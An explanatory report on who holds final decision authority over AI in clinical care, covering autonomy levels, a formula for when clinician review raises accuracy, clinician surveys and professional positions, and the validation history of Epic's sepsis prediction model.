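# Who Makes the Final Decision in Clinical AI: Clinicians' Authority over Diagnosis, Prescribing and Treatment

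## What it means for a clinician to keep the final decision

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software used in patient care. It analyzes scans, estimates the risk of an infection, suggests a diagnosis or drafts a prescription. Older systems each do one narrow job. Many newer ones are built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can question a patient or work through a medical record. As the software has become more accurate, it has raised the question of who decides what happens to the patient when the clinician and the software disagree, or when no clinician has looked at the case.

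Professional bodies insist that a clinician makes the final decision. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, holds that a licensed physician must review every AI output and keep final authority over it before it affects care (WMA, 2025). The World Health Professions Alliance speaks for 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. In its *EB158 Individual Statement* to the World Health Organization, it asked for rules under which licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority".

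Final authority is the power and duty to decide what care a patient gets, including the power to reject the AI's recommendations. Clinicians may want it for patient safety, because they expect to catch harmful errors. They may also want it for professional status, because the right to diagnose and prescribe sets them apart from everyone else who knows some medicine. The same clinician can have both motives, which makes them hard to separate.

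### The licence and the signature

Medical licensing restricts who may perform certain acts, not who may have medical knowledge. New York's statute on physicians, *article 131*, published by the New York State Education Department (NYSED), defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing" for any human disease, injury or physical condition. Only people with a licence or another authorisation under the article may do those things. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) gives nearly the same definition but adds mental conditions.

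The rule that reserves medical decisions for licensed physicians has always allowed some exceptions. In New York, residents and medical students may practise in hospitals without a licence, within limits. A New York physician can also issue a standing order, which covers patients the physician has never met. Under such an order, a nurse may vaccinate people, treat an opioid overdose, or run tests and place intravenous lines in patients who meet the criteria for severe sepsis. The physician has made the decision in advance for a whole class of patients. Someone who approves the rules by which software renews prescriptions might claim to be doing much the same, although the New York provisions concern nurses and pharmacists, who are themselves licensed.

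A signature ties a reserved act, such as prescribing, to a named person. The General Medical Council (GMC), the UK regulator of doctors, separates proposing a medicine from prescribing it in *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*. Physician associates, who work alongside doctors, may propose a prescription-only drug, but an authorised prescriber must review and sign the proposal. Under the guidance, the prescriber must be satisfied that the patient needs the drug, that it suits this patient, that the decision is within the prescriber's own competence, and that there is enough information to go ahead safely. The GMC wrote this about proposals from human colleagues, but a doctor who signs a prescription drafted by software is in a very similar position.

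The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline physicians in the United States, addresses AI in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under this guidance, a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to explain why, and following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reason and be prepared to defend it. Physicians therefore have to make their own judgement whether or not they follow the recommendation.

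In a routine case, a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for three years is running out, and the prescriber receives a request for another 90 days' supply. The GMC says that at each review the prescriber should confirm that the patient takes the drug as directed and check that it is still needed, effective and tolerated. An early or late request may mean that the patient is skipping doses. The record contains some of this information, but it omits things like dizziness that the patient hasn't mentioned to anyone.

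### From advice only to autonomous AI

Software can enter that renewal at several points, and the arrangements differ most in what happens when the clinician does nothing.

| Arrangement | What happens to the renewal | If no clinician acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The clinician makes the decision and writes the renewal; the AI warns that the last kidney test is two years old | No drug goes out |
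| Approval before action | The AI drafts the renewal; a clinician signs, changes or rejects it | No drug goes out |
| Veto | The AI schedules the renewal for that evening and alerts a clinician, who can cancel it | The drug goes out |
| Review after action | The AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy at once; a clinician checks it, or a sample of such renewals, later | The drug has already gone out |

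Any of these arrangements can include escalation, in which the AI hands a case to a clinician because a rule requires it (for example, when blood pressure is above a set limit) or because the software's confidence is low. AI is autonomous when its individual decisions take effect without a clinician reviewing each one, so it is still autonomous if clinicians review only a sample afterward. An arrangement that gives clinicians a veto can also become autonomous in practice if they leave the alerts unread, because the renewals then go out unreviewed regardless of the protocol.

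Software that acts without approval for each action is already familiar in a few areas of medicine. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 8,532 registered studies partly by who keeps authority. In 184 of them, the system itself changed a treatment setting, such as an infusion rate, without needing a person to authorise each adjustment. About 130 of those trials concerned insulin delivery, where the software doses so often that requiring a person to approve every dose would defeat the purpose.

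The phrase "human in the loop" is a poor guide to which arrangement a hospital is using, because sources use it differently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for systems in which a person reviews the output and determines whether and how to use it, and uses "human on the loop" when the AI acts first and staff check later. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, uses the phrase more loosely, including actions that the software executes automatically as well as actions that wait for a clinician's confirmation or require escalation. The WMA's definition calls for a physician to review all outputs before they shape care, yet its preamble accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. Those two passages are hard to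 reconcile unless accountability can mean checking afterwards.

"Autonomous" is also used inconsistently. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a nationwide survey, calls an AI "conditional autonomous" when it fills in a prescription for a physician to accept, modify or veto. This is approval before action in the table's terms.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale with more official weight, because it governs the wording of the codes US physicians use for billing. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes classified on this scale. *CPT Appendix S*, which an AMA panel revised in May 2026, divides software by its output. Assistive software presents relevant data and draws no conclusion. Augmentative software produces a score or category that contributes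 to how the physician manages the patient. Autonomous software interprets the data itself, at three levels. At Level I, a physician must implement or reject the recommendation, which is again approval before action. Level II software must allow a reasonable opportunity to stop the action beforehand, which is a veto. Level III software starts treatment by itself, and physicians can step in and review its performance, typically over many interventions. A patient therefore cannot tell from an "autonomous" billing code whether a doctor approved the decision.

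*BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers another scale, adapted from the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It observes that the clinician's job shifts from doing the task to supervising and handling exceptions as the levels rise. But *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) points out that medicine, unlike aviation, has no standard levels of AI autonomy.

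### How a check can fail

Signing a prescription renewal drafted by AI is different work from writing one. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It warns that this arrangement assumes people review consistently well, which they often do not.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that lead hospitals to buy the software, make it worse. A wrongful override is the opposite mistake, in which the clinician rejects correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, classes the first as over-reliance and the second as under-reliance. Deskilling happens more slowly, as people who have come to rely on a machine for a task lose the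 ability to do it alone and some of their ability to notice the machine's errors.

A clinician's presence is therefore weak evidence that the machine's output is being properly checked. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that a clinician without enough knowledge, authority, time, information or independence merely confirms that output. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests asking, as a practical test, whether the clinician could carry on safely if the system went down.

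A check can be evaluated with process measures or outcome measures. A process measure scores what the clinician or the software did, such as whether each renewal was correct. An outcome measure scores what happened to the patient, such as blood pressure a year later or whether the patient had a stroke. Process measures are quicker to collect, but a good score does not necessarily mean that patients' health improved. They can also mislead. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when clinicians change little in an AI draft, the draft may be accurate or the clinicians may be careless. A disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong, either. In a study they cite, AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human staff.

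### When review raises accuracy

Accuracy is a process measure, but it allows a simple calculation of when human review helps. Suppose the AI proposes the right decision with probability a. A clinician reviews every proposal, corrects a share c of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrides a share o of its correct answers. The correct answers that survive review make up a − a·o of all cases. The corrected errors add (1 − a)c. Accuracy after review is then:

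a + (1 − a)c − a·o

Review helps when the errors it removes, (1 − a)c, outnumber the errors it introduces, a·o. Rearranging that inequality gives c > a(c + o), so review raises accuracy only while:

a < c/(c + o)

Suppose a clinician reviews an AI's decisions on 1,000 prescription renewals, correcting half of its errors (c = 50%) and wrongly overriding 5% of its correct answers (o = 5%). If the AI is 90% accurate, it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The clinician fixes 50 of the errors but wrongly overrides 45 of the correct answers, which raises accuracy slightly to 90.5%. If the AI is 95% accurate, the clinician fixes 25 of its 50 errors but wrongly overrides an average of 47.5 of its 950 correct answers, which lowers accuracy to 92.75%. The break-even point is 0.50/0.55, or about 90.9%, and the clinician's review lowers accuracy when the AI is more accurate than that.

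The same clinician can improve the results of a less accurate AI and worsen those of a more accurate one, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct proposals to wrongly override. At 95% accuracy, the AI makes 19 correct proposals for every wrong one, so the clinician's review improves overall accuracy only if the share of errors caught is more than 19 times the share of correct proposals wrongly overridden. A clinician who catches half the errors must therefore wrongly override less than about 2.6% of correct proposals, or less than about 0.5% if the AI is 99% accurate.

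In practice, c and o vary a good deal with the task. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time when their own first answer had been right. This rate cannot be used directly in the formula because it covers only cases where the first answer was right.

If the reviewer ignores the AI and decides afresh, with the same probability r of being right in every case, then c equals r and o equals 1 − r. The break-even point is then r, so review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, proves the same condition for any group of cases that a system hands to a person, and the break-even point in its experiment was about where the proof placed it. The pattern also appears in medicine and elsewhere.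 *RareLens* (2026), a paper on rare diseases, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI tended to lose accuracy when the AI alone performed better than the people alone.

Escalation can succeed where blanket review fails, because the condition applies to the cases under review and not to the AI's overall score. Suppose the AI that is 95% accurate flags 100 of its 1,000 renewals as doubtful, and is right on only 70 of those. The same clinician, reviewing just the flagged cases, fixes 15 errors and introduces 3.5, which raises overall accuracy to 96.15%. This depends on the AI flagging the right cases, since the clinician doesn't review errors the AI makes confidently.

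It also depends on the clinician and the AI making different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only by not failing on the same cases for the same reasons as the first, and it proposes a way for health systems to audit how much their failures overlap. An out-of-date medication list that misleads the software may well mislead the doctor who reads it too, and c for that kind of error will then be close to zero.

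### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives every error equal weight. Lisinopril can injure a fetus, so renewing it for a patient who has become pregnant is far worse than delaying a sound renewal by a day. In the example with the 95% accurate AI, review removed 25 errors and added 47.5. It would still reduce total harm if the errors it removed were, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as those it added. That is plausible for a drug with rare but grave risks. But a wrongful override can also do grave harm if the patient goes without treatment for weeks.

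Review also takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for financial paperwork that also applies to clinical review. Let a be the AI's accuracy, k the cost of a review, L the loss from an error, and r the share of cases still wrong after review. Review is worthwhile only if a < 1 − r − k/L. With the 90% accurate AI above, r is 9.5%, so a review must cost less than 0.5% of the loss from an error. The clinician performs 200 reviews for each net error avoided. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for a skin cream, so no single accuracy threshold suits both.

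A clinician's c and o can also change. AHRQ warns that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely errs, so c may fall as a rises, and deskilling would lower c further over the years. On the other hand, a clinician may know things the AI does not, such as that the patient called yesterday about a cough or has stopped taking the tablets. A trial on written cases cannot measure the benefit of such knowledge, because everyone in it sees the same page. Such a trial may therefore understate the value of review in a clinic, and it also overstates the AI's accuracy there if the missing facts would have changed the right answer.

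A clinician's signature also provides accountability, which measures of accuracy don't capture. A patient harmed by a bad renewal can demand an explanation from the person who signed it, and a medical board can discipline that person. The FSMB acknowledges that state boards regulate physicians and have no power over the tools. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on autonomous prescribing, argues that a clinician's authority preserves accountability while the AI only advises, and that autonomy removes this safeguard by design. A signature can make a clinician accountable even if the review behind it catches very little. That arrangement may be unfair, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* objects to placing the whole responsibility on a doctor who cannot inspect the training data or control the updates. The boards have begun to plan for care without a signature on each decision.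 In May 2026 the FSMB announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI in medical practice, particularly for tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician.

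## What clinicians say about AI that decides alone

Clinicians who answer surveys mostly oppose letting AI prescribe by itself, though less firmly for the most routine prescriptions. *The Clinician's Veto* (June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It analysed answers from 136 prescribers (102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and 4 physician assistants) to an anonymous online questionnaire sent to email lists at several US institutions. Most were already familiar with AI, and 86% used it somewhere in their work.

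### Support by drug and by patient

The respondents said whether they would support, oppose or feel neutral about AI agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. They answered separately for refills and new prescriptions, low-risk and high-risk drugs, and patients with and without complex medical needs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs in patients without complex needs, and fell to 14% for those with complex needs. For all new prescriptions and all refills of high-risk drugs, support was 5% or lower and opposition exceeded 83%.

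The drug's risk does not fully explain this pattern, because new prescriptions for low-risk drugs also had almost no support. A refill continues a decision a clinician has already made, but a new prescription requires someone to diagnose the patient, and respondents seem to have been especially unwilling to give up that step. The questionnaire did not define "low-risk", so one respondent may have been thinking of a skin cream and another of a blood-pressure tablet.

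### The safeguard that most respondents required

The researchers then described an agent that escalates a case when its confidence falls below a set threshold. This depends on the agent being well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it sends out every renewal in which it is at least 95% confident. If it is well calibrated, at most about 5 in 100 of those renewals will be wrong, but if it is overconfident, 15 in 100 might be wrong, and no clinician will see them. *The Clinician's Veto* warns that large language models are prone to overconfidence.

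When the researchers asked how much a calibrated escalation mechanism affected respondents' willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. The question offered no answer for people who would refuse either way. Given how many respondents opposed AI prescribing in the earlier questions, the 67.4% probably includes a good number of these people, so it does not show that two-thirds would permit AI prescribing with the mechanism. The researchers concluded that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing even with calibration.

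Respondents also rated safety on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never escalates. The calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. Oddly, respondents thought an unreliable safeguard was less safe than none. That could be true if staff trusted it and became less careful, but respondents may have just disliked the word "uncalibrated".

No single party had majority support to set the threshold. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose either a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body that includes patients. The choice matters because the threshold determines how many decisions clinicians keep. If it is high enough, nearly every case goes to a clinician, who must approve the AI's decision before it takes effect. *The Clinician's Veto* accepts this consequence, arguing that its safety conditions remove much of what people usually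 mean by autonomy and leave something closer to heavily supervised decision support.

An agent's uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from the case itself, as when several drugs are defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour one. It is epistemic when it comes from gaps in what the agent has learned, as when its training data contain few similar patients. The researchers described one case of each kind without using either term, and 59.8% of respondents said the two needed fundamentally different approaches.

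When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the options with the AI's confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. For an unfamiliar kind of patient, 46.9% wanted only the data and 36.9% wanted the options. Hiding the AI's suggestion for these patients guards against automation bias, but the clinician then decides without the AI's help and can be no more accurate than they would be alone.

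### Who answers for a bad reaction

The survey also included four scenarios in which an AI agent wrote a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. In two of them, the agent neither disclosed its confidence nor escalated the case. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. Each pair had one confident agent and one unsure agent. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

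On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals in every scenario. The gap was smaller when an uncertain agent had escalated the case and the clinician had agreed with it. The average for the individuals understates how responsible respondents thought the clinician was, because it includes the patient, who was rated least responsible in every scenario despite having consented to the AI.

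When the agent had not escalated, respondents blamed the AI organisations 0.29 of a point more if the agent had been confident. When it had escalated, they blamed the clinician who agreed with it 0.16 of a point less if it had been confident. *The Clinician's Veto* interprets the second result as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can exercise real judgement in a case known to be uncertain. The result could also mean that respondents partly excused the clinician for agreeing with a confident AI. The FSMB's guidance does not allow that excuse, since it expects physicians to have their own reasons for following AI.

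Most respondents came from a single university hospital system. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer an emailed survey on a polarising subject, and the researchers expect some bias towards negative answers. They did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility for an escalated case if they had too little time to get to know it, as would be true of many reviews in a busy clinic.

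### Other surveys and interviews

In a poll in Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*, 99% of respondents agreed that physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations. Sermo, which runs online polls of clinicians, collected all 116 responses within five hours on 30 July 2026. It describes the results as the views of physicians, but the respondents included nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

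Respondents almost all supported physicians' final authority, but they disagreed about what it requires. When Sermo asked about giving AI recommendations directly to patients, 42% said that a physician should always review them first. Another 49% would allow direct recommendations in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow them in most situations. More than half of the respondents therefore accepted both physicians' final authority and some advice that no physician has checked. They may have understood final authority as the power to step in, which is compatible with vetoing an AI's decision or reviewing it after the AI has acted.

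The AMA's survey is much larger, with 1,692 physicians, but it is mainly about use. In its press release, the AMA (2026) reported that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The full results, in the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show that this figure is for "awareness or use", combining the 72% who used at least one application with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered. The most common application was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. Most of these physicians have therefore accepted AI for clerical and reference tasks, but the results give little indication of whether they would let it decide anything. They do want a say in its adoption, with 55% wishing to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice and another 30% wanting to be responsible for it.

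For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 general practitioners (GPs), nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in England's West Midlands about patients with several long-term conditions. The GPs considered a hypothetical case in which an AI tool could compare antidepressants for a patient whose other drugs might interact badly with them. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the tool advised. Professional bodies mention the patient's role less often when they discuss final authority.

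Some of the same people expected to do little checking. Eleven said they would be comfortable trusting the tool when it suggested a familiar course of action. One GP said he would probably not double-check it, because checking would "do away with the value of it". Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were predicting their own behaviour, but the behaviour they predicted closely resembles automation bias.

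Most of what this research reports about patients comes from clinicians. All 20 people interviewed by Cooper and colleagues expected public opinion to affect whether patients accepted such a tool, and 12 said that older patients often struggled with technology or objected to it. Busch and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed hospital patients themselves, in several countries. *The Clinician's Veto* cites that survey, along with the AMA's, to support the view that autonomous AI is unlikely to operate without at least nominal sign-off from a clinician.

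Patients' behavior may differ from what they tell a researcher in a hospital. In the AMA's survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI for health questions, but only 8% said most disclosed it. When a patient follows a chatbot's advice at home, no clinician is involved in the decision.

### The positions of professional bodies

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians and should not make decisions autonomously. The policies also oppose health insurers' use of AI in place of physician review when deciding what to cover. An earlier proposal for that meeting (AMA, 2026) went further, calling on the AMA to draft model laws declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. These laws would also forbid the Federation of State Medical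 Boards (FSMB) from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

In August the AMA published a broader framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), with the Digital Medicine Society. It names five lasting responsibilities of physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and preparing future physicians. "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," the AMA writes. It wants physicians to have a central part in deciding which responsibilities they keep and which can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology. The AMA still insists that AI cannot replace physicians, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

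By October the AMA had a separate framework for AI agents, which requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*, in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review). In November the association ruled out licensing AI as a physician, and it explains why in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. These two positions are compatible if good evidence can justify allowing software to perform particular acts but never granting it a general licence. Both are harder to reconcile with June's rule against autonomous decision-makers.

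The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, takes a similar position. According to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, the College and the AMA both say AI must remain in a "supportive role" to "ensure maximum benefit and minimum harm ...". Because this position is tied to safety, evidence that autonomous AI harmed fewer patients would count against it.

### The reasons clinicians give

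**Patient safety.** "Benefits do not outweigh risks," wrote one respondent to *The Clinician's Veto*. Others mentioned invented information and poor handling of doses and drug interactions. Another objection was that refill requests show prescribers how often a patient is being seen and when follow-up is due, a prompt they would lose even if an AI handled every refill correctly. In the AMA's survey, 70% of physicians were concerned about loss of skills among students and residents, but only 28% about their own. The AMA also says in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the full effect of AI on patient outcomes is still undetermined.

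**Knowledge of the patient.** Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant in neurological intensive care, told Advisory Board of several occasions when the scans and scores showed no change but something felt wrong. "AI saw stable data. I saw the patient," she said. Her stories are persuasive, but they don't show how often such instincts are wrong. Half of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed also said that experienced clinicians pick up cues that software would miss. This is a good reason for a clinician to see or speak to the patient, but a weaker reason to require a signature from one who reviews the AI's proposal in an inbox, with only the same record the AI had.

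**Liability.** The main worry in the written comments to *The Clinician's Veto* was that clinicians would be blamed for the AI's mistakes. One commenter called AI "just another source of liability with limited improvement in patient care". Physicians in the AMA's survey ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI. But liability can also be a reason to give up the decision. One GP told Cooper and colleagues that he would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for the AI's errors. Clinicians who fear blame will want to control the decision as long as they are legally responsible for it, but they might be glad to give up control if the responsibility went with it.

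**Distrust of commercial influence.** Another respondent to *The Clinician's Veto* worried about "whether pharma or AI companies are able to influence the AI recommendations". The AMA has a similar fear about corporate ownership of medical practices, which it also opposed at its June meeting. Marta Van Beek, an AMA board member, said that medical decisions should remain with physicians "rather than corporate interests", according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Review by a clinician should stop a plainly unsuitable drug from being prescribed for commercial reasons, but it may do little about an AI that always favours the more expensive of two suitable drugs, because each prescription would look reasonable.

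A GP in the interviews feared a loss of autonomy in which "we become the servants of an AI". Cooper and colleagues found that clinicians took professional pride in handling cases that fall outside the usual guidelines. This pride is partly about status, but it is also clinically useful because guidelines for single diseases often conflict in a patient who has several.

### What a stated reason can prove about a motive

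The reasons clinicians give show which arguments they find good, or at least expect others to accept. Those reasons are weaker evidence of why clinicians hold their views. Few people will tell a researcher that they want to protect their standing or income, and some may not recognise the motive in themselves. On a broad question, such as whether physicians should keep final authority, a physician worried about patients and one worried about the profession can both say yes, so Sermo's 99% figure does not show which concern motivated respondents.

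Respondents to *The Clinician's Veto* were less supportive of AI refills of low-risk drugs for complex patients, for whom mistakes are more likely, than for simpler ones. This suggests that safety had some influence on their answers. Refilling the drug is the same professional privilege in both cases, so respondents who cared only about status should have supported both equally. However, the difference amounts to about 13 people, and fear of liability could also explain it.

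Sermo's poll also included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. If 99% of 116 people agreed, only one can have dissented, so nearly all of them endorsed the authority of physicians. They are unlikely to have done so to protect their own status, unless they read "physicians" as meaning clinicians in general.

A more revealing question is whether clinicians would give up the final decision if good trials showed that patients did better when clinicians did not have it. None of these surveys reports an answer. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, came close to the subject when he responded to claims that AI already outperforms physicians at several medical tasks. He doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called "an art". Accuracy figures cannot refute this defence, so it must rest on something besides safety, perhaps status or the value patients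 place on human care.

Physicians may be right that the software is dangerous even if they have a selfish motive for keeping control of prescribing. Only evidence about what happens to patients can show whether it is.

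## Data scientists and a hospital sepsis alert

A clinician can have the final say over a patient's treatment but no say over the analysis behind the AI's advice. Before an alert reaches the ward, someone has to choose the data the model learns from, define the outcome it predicts, validate it by testing its predictions on the hospital's own patients, and set the score that triggers an alert. Later, someone has to watch for drift, a change in the model's behaviour as patients or practices change, and be able to switch the model off. Data scientists share this work with software companies, hospital committees and clinicians who have technical training. The Epic Sepsis Model had problems at nearly every one of these steps.

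### A vendor's model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

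The model used a weighted formula to turn information in the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and updated the score several times an hour. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic built the model on data from three health care organisations it did not name. Epic suggested an alert threshold between five and eight, and the operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose six. The alerts were advisory, so clinicians were free to ignore them.

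### The Michigan validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at Michigan, and his colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would produce 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

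At a threshold of six, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%). Only 843 of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. In most of the 843 cases, clinicians had already given antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one in every 38 patients flagged.

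Clinicians' authority over treatment could do little about the cases the model missed. A doctor can dismiss a false alert, but a missed case produces no alert to review, so the doctor must recognise the sepsis unaided. A doctor who sees a few cases a month also can't easily tell that the model misses two-thirds of them. The Michigan team could measure the miss rate because it had the scores and outcomes for every patient.

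In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the two sets of results to how sepsis was defined. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. A colleague who checked only Epic's calculations might therefore have found nothing wrong.

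### Drift and switching off

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert each day across these hospitals rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

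The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even accurate alerts can be a burden when staff are overstretched. Michigan was able to stop the alerts without waiting for Epic to revise the model.

### The revised model

Other hospitals also had disappointing results with the original model. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Wong, Currey and colleagues list that study among several that found the model poor at separating patients with sepsis from the rest. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more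 people with several conditions.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the tuned version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above Epic's own figures, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted, depending on the site.

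The accuracy reported in this study may be somewhat inflated. Its definition of sepsis required clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to order both. The researchers thought the effect was probably limited, since the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went into use.

Hospitals still have to set their own thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could miss many patients or give staff too many alerts. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to handle between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

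A later meta-analysis found an average AUC of only 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the pooled studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The four-site results support Epic on this point.

A high AUC does not show that patients did better, and the four-site study did not test whether the new model saved lives. The evidence is more encouraging for TREWS, which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a prospective trial at several sites in which sepsis deaths fell. The paper attributes much of this to the clinicians' part in the design, but acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's model also differed in their training data, the outcome they predicted and the support hospitals gave them.

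### Which scores to count

The same model can look excellent or useless depending on which of its scores an analyst counts. Kamran and colleagues showed this for the original model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows it for the revised model, using 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston.

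| Model and study | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Kamran and colleagues | All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| | Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| | Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Revised, Tuttle and colleagues | One peak score per stay | 0.86 |
| | Scores throughout the stay, each compared with the next eight hours | 0.62 |
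| | The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 |

The original model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected sepsis and the alert added nothing new. When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the first sign of treatment, the model performed slightly worse than chance. But some of that drop may have occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay.

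At Tufts, the model ran silently, so its alerts could not influence care. The analysis with one score per stay used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never had sepsis. Ward staff could not select scores this way, because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores as they would arrive in practice, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

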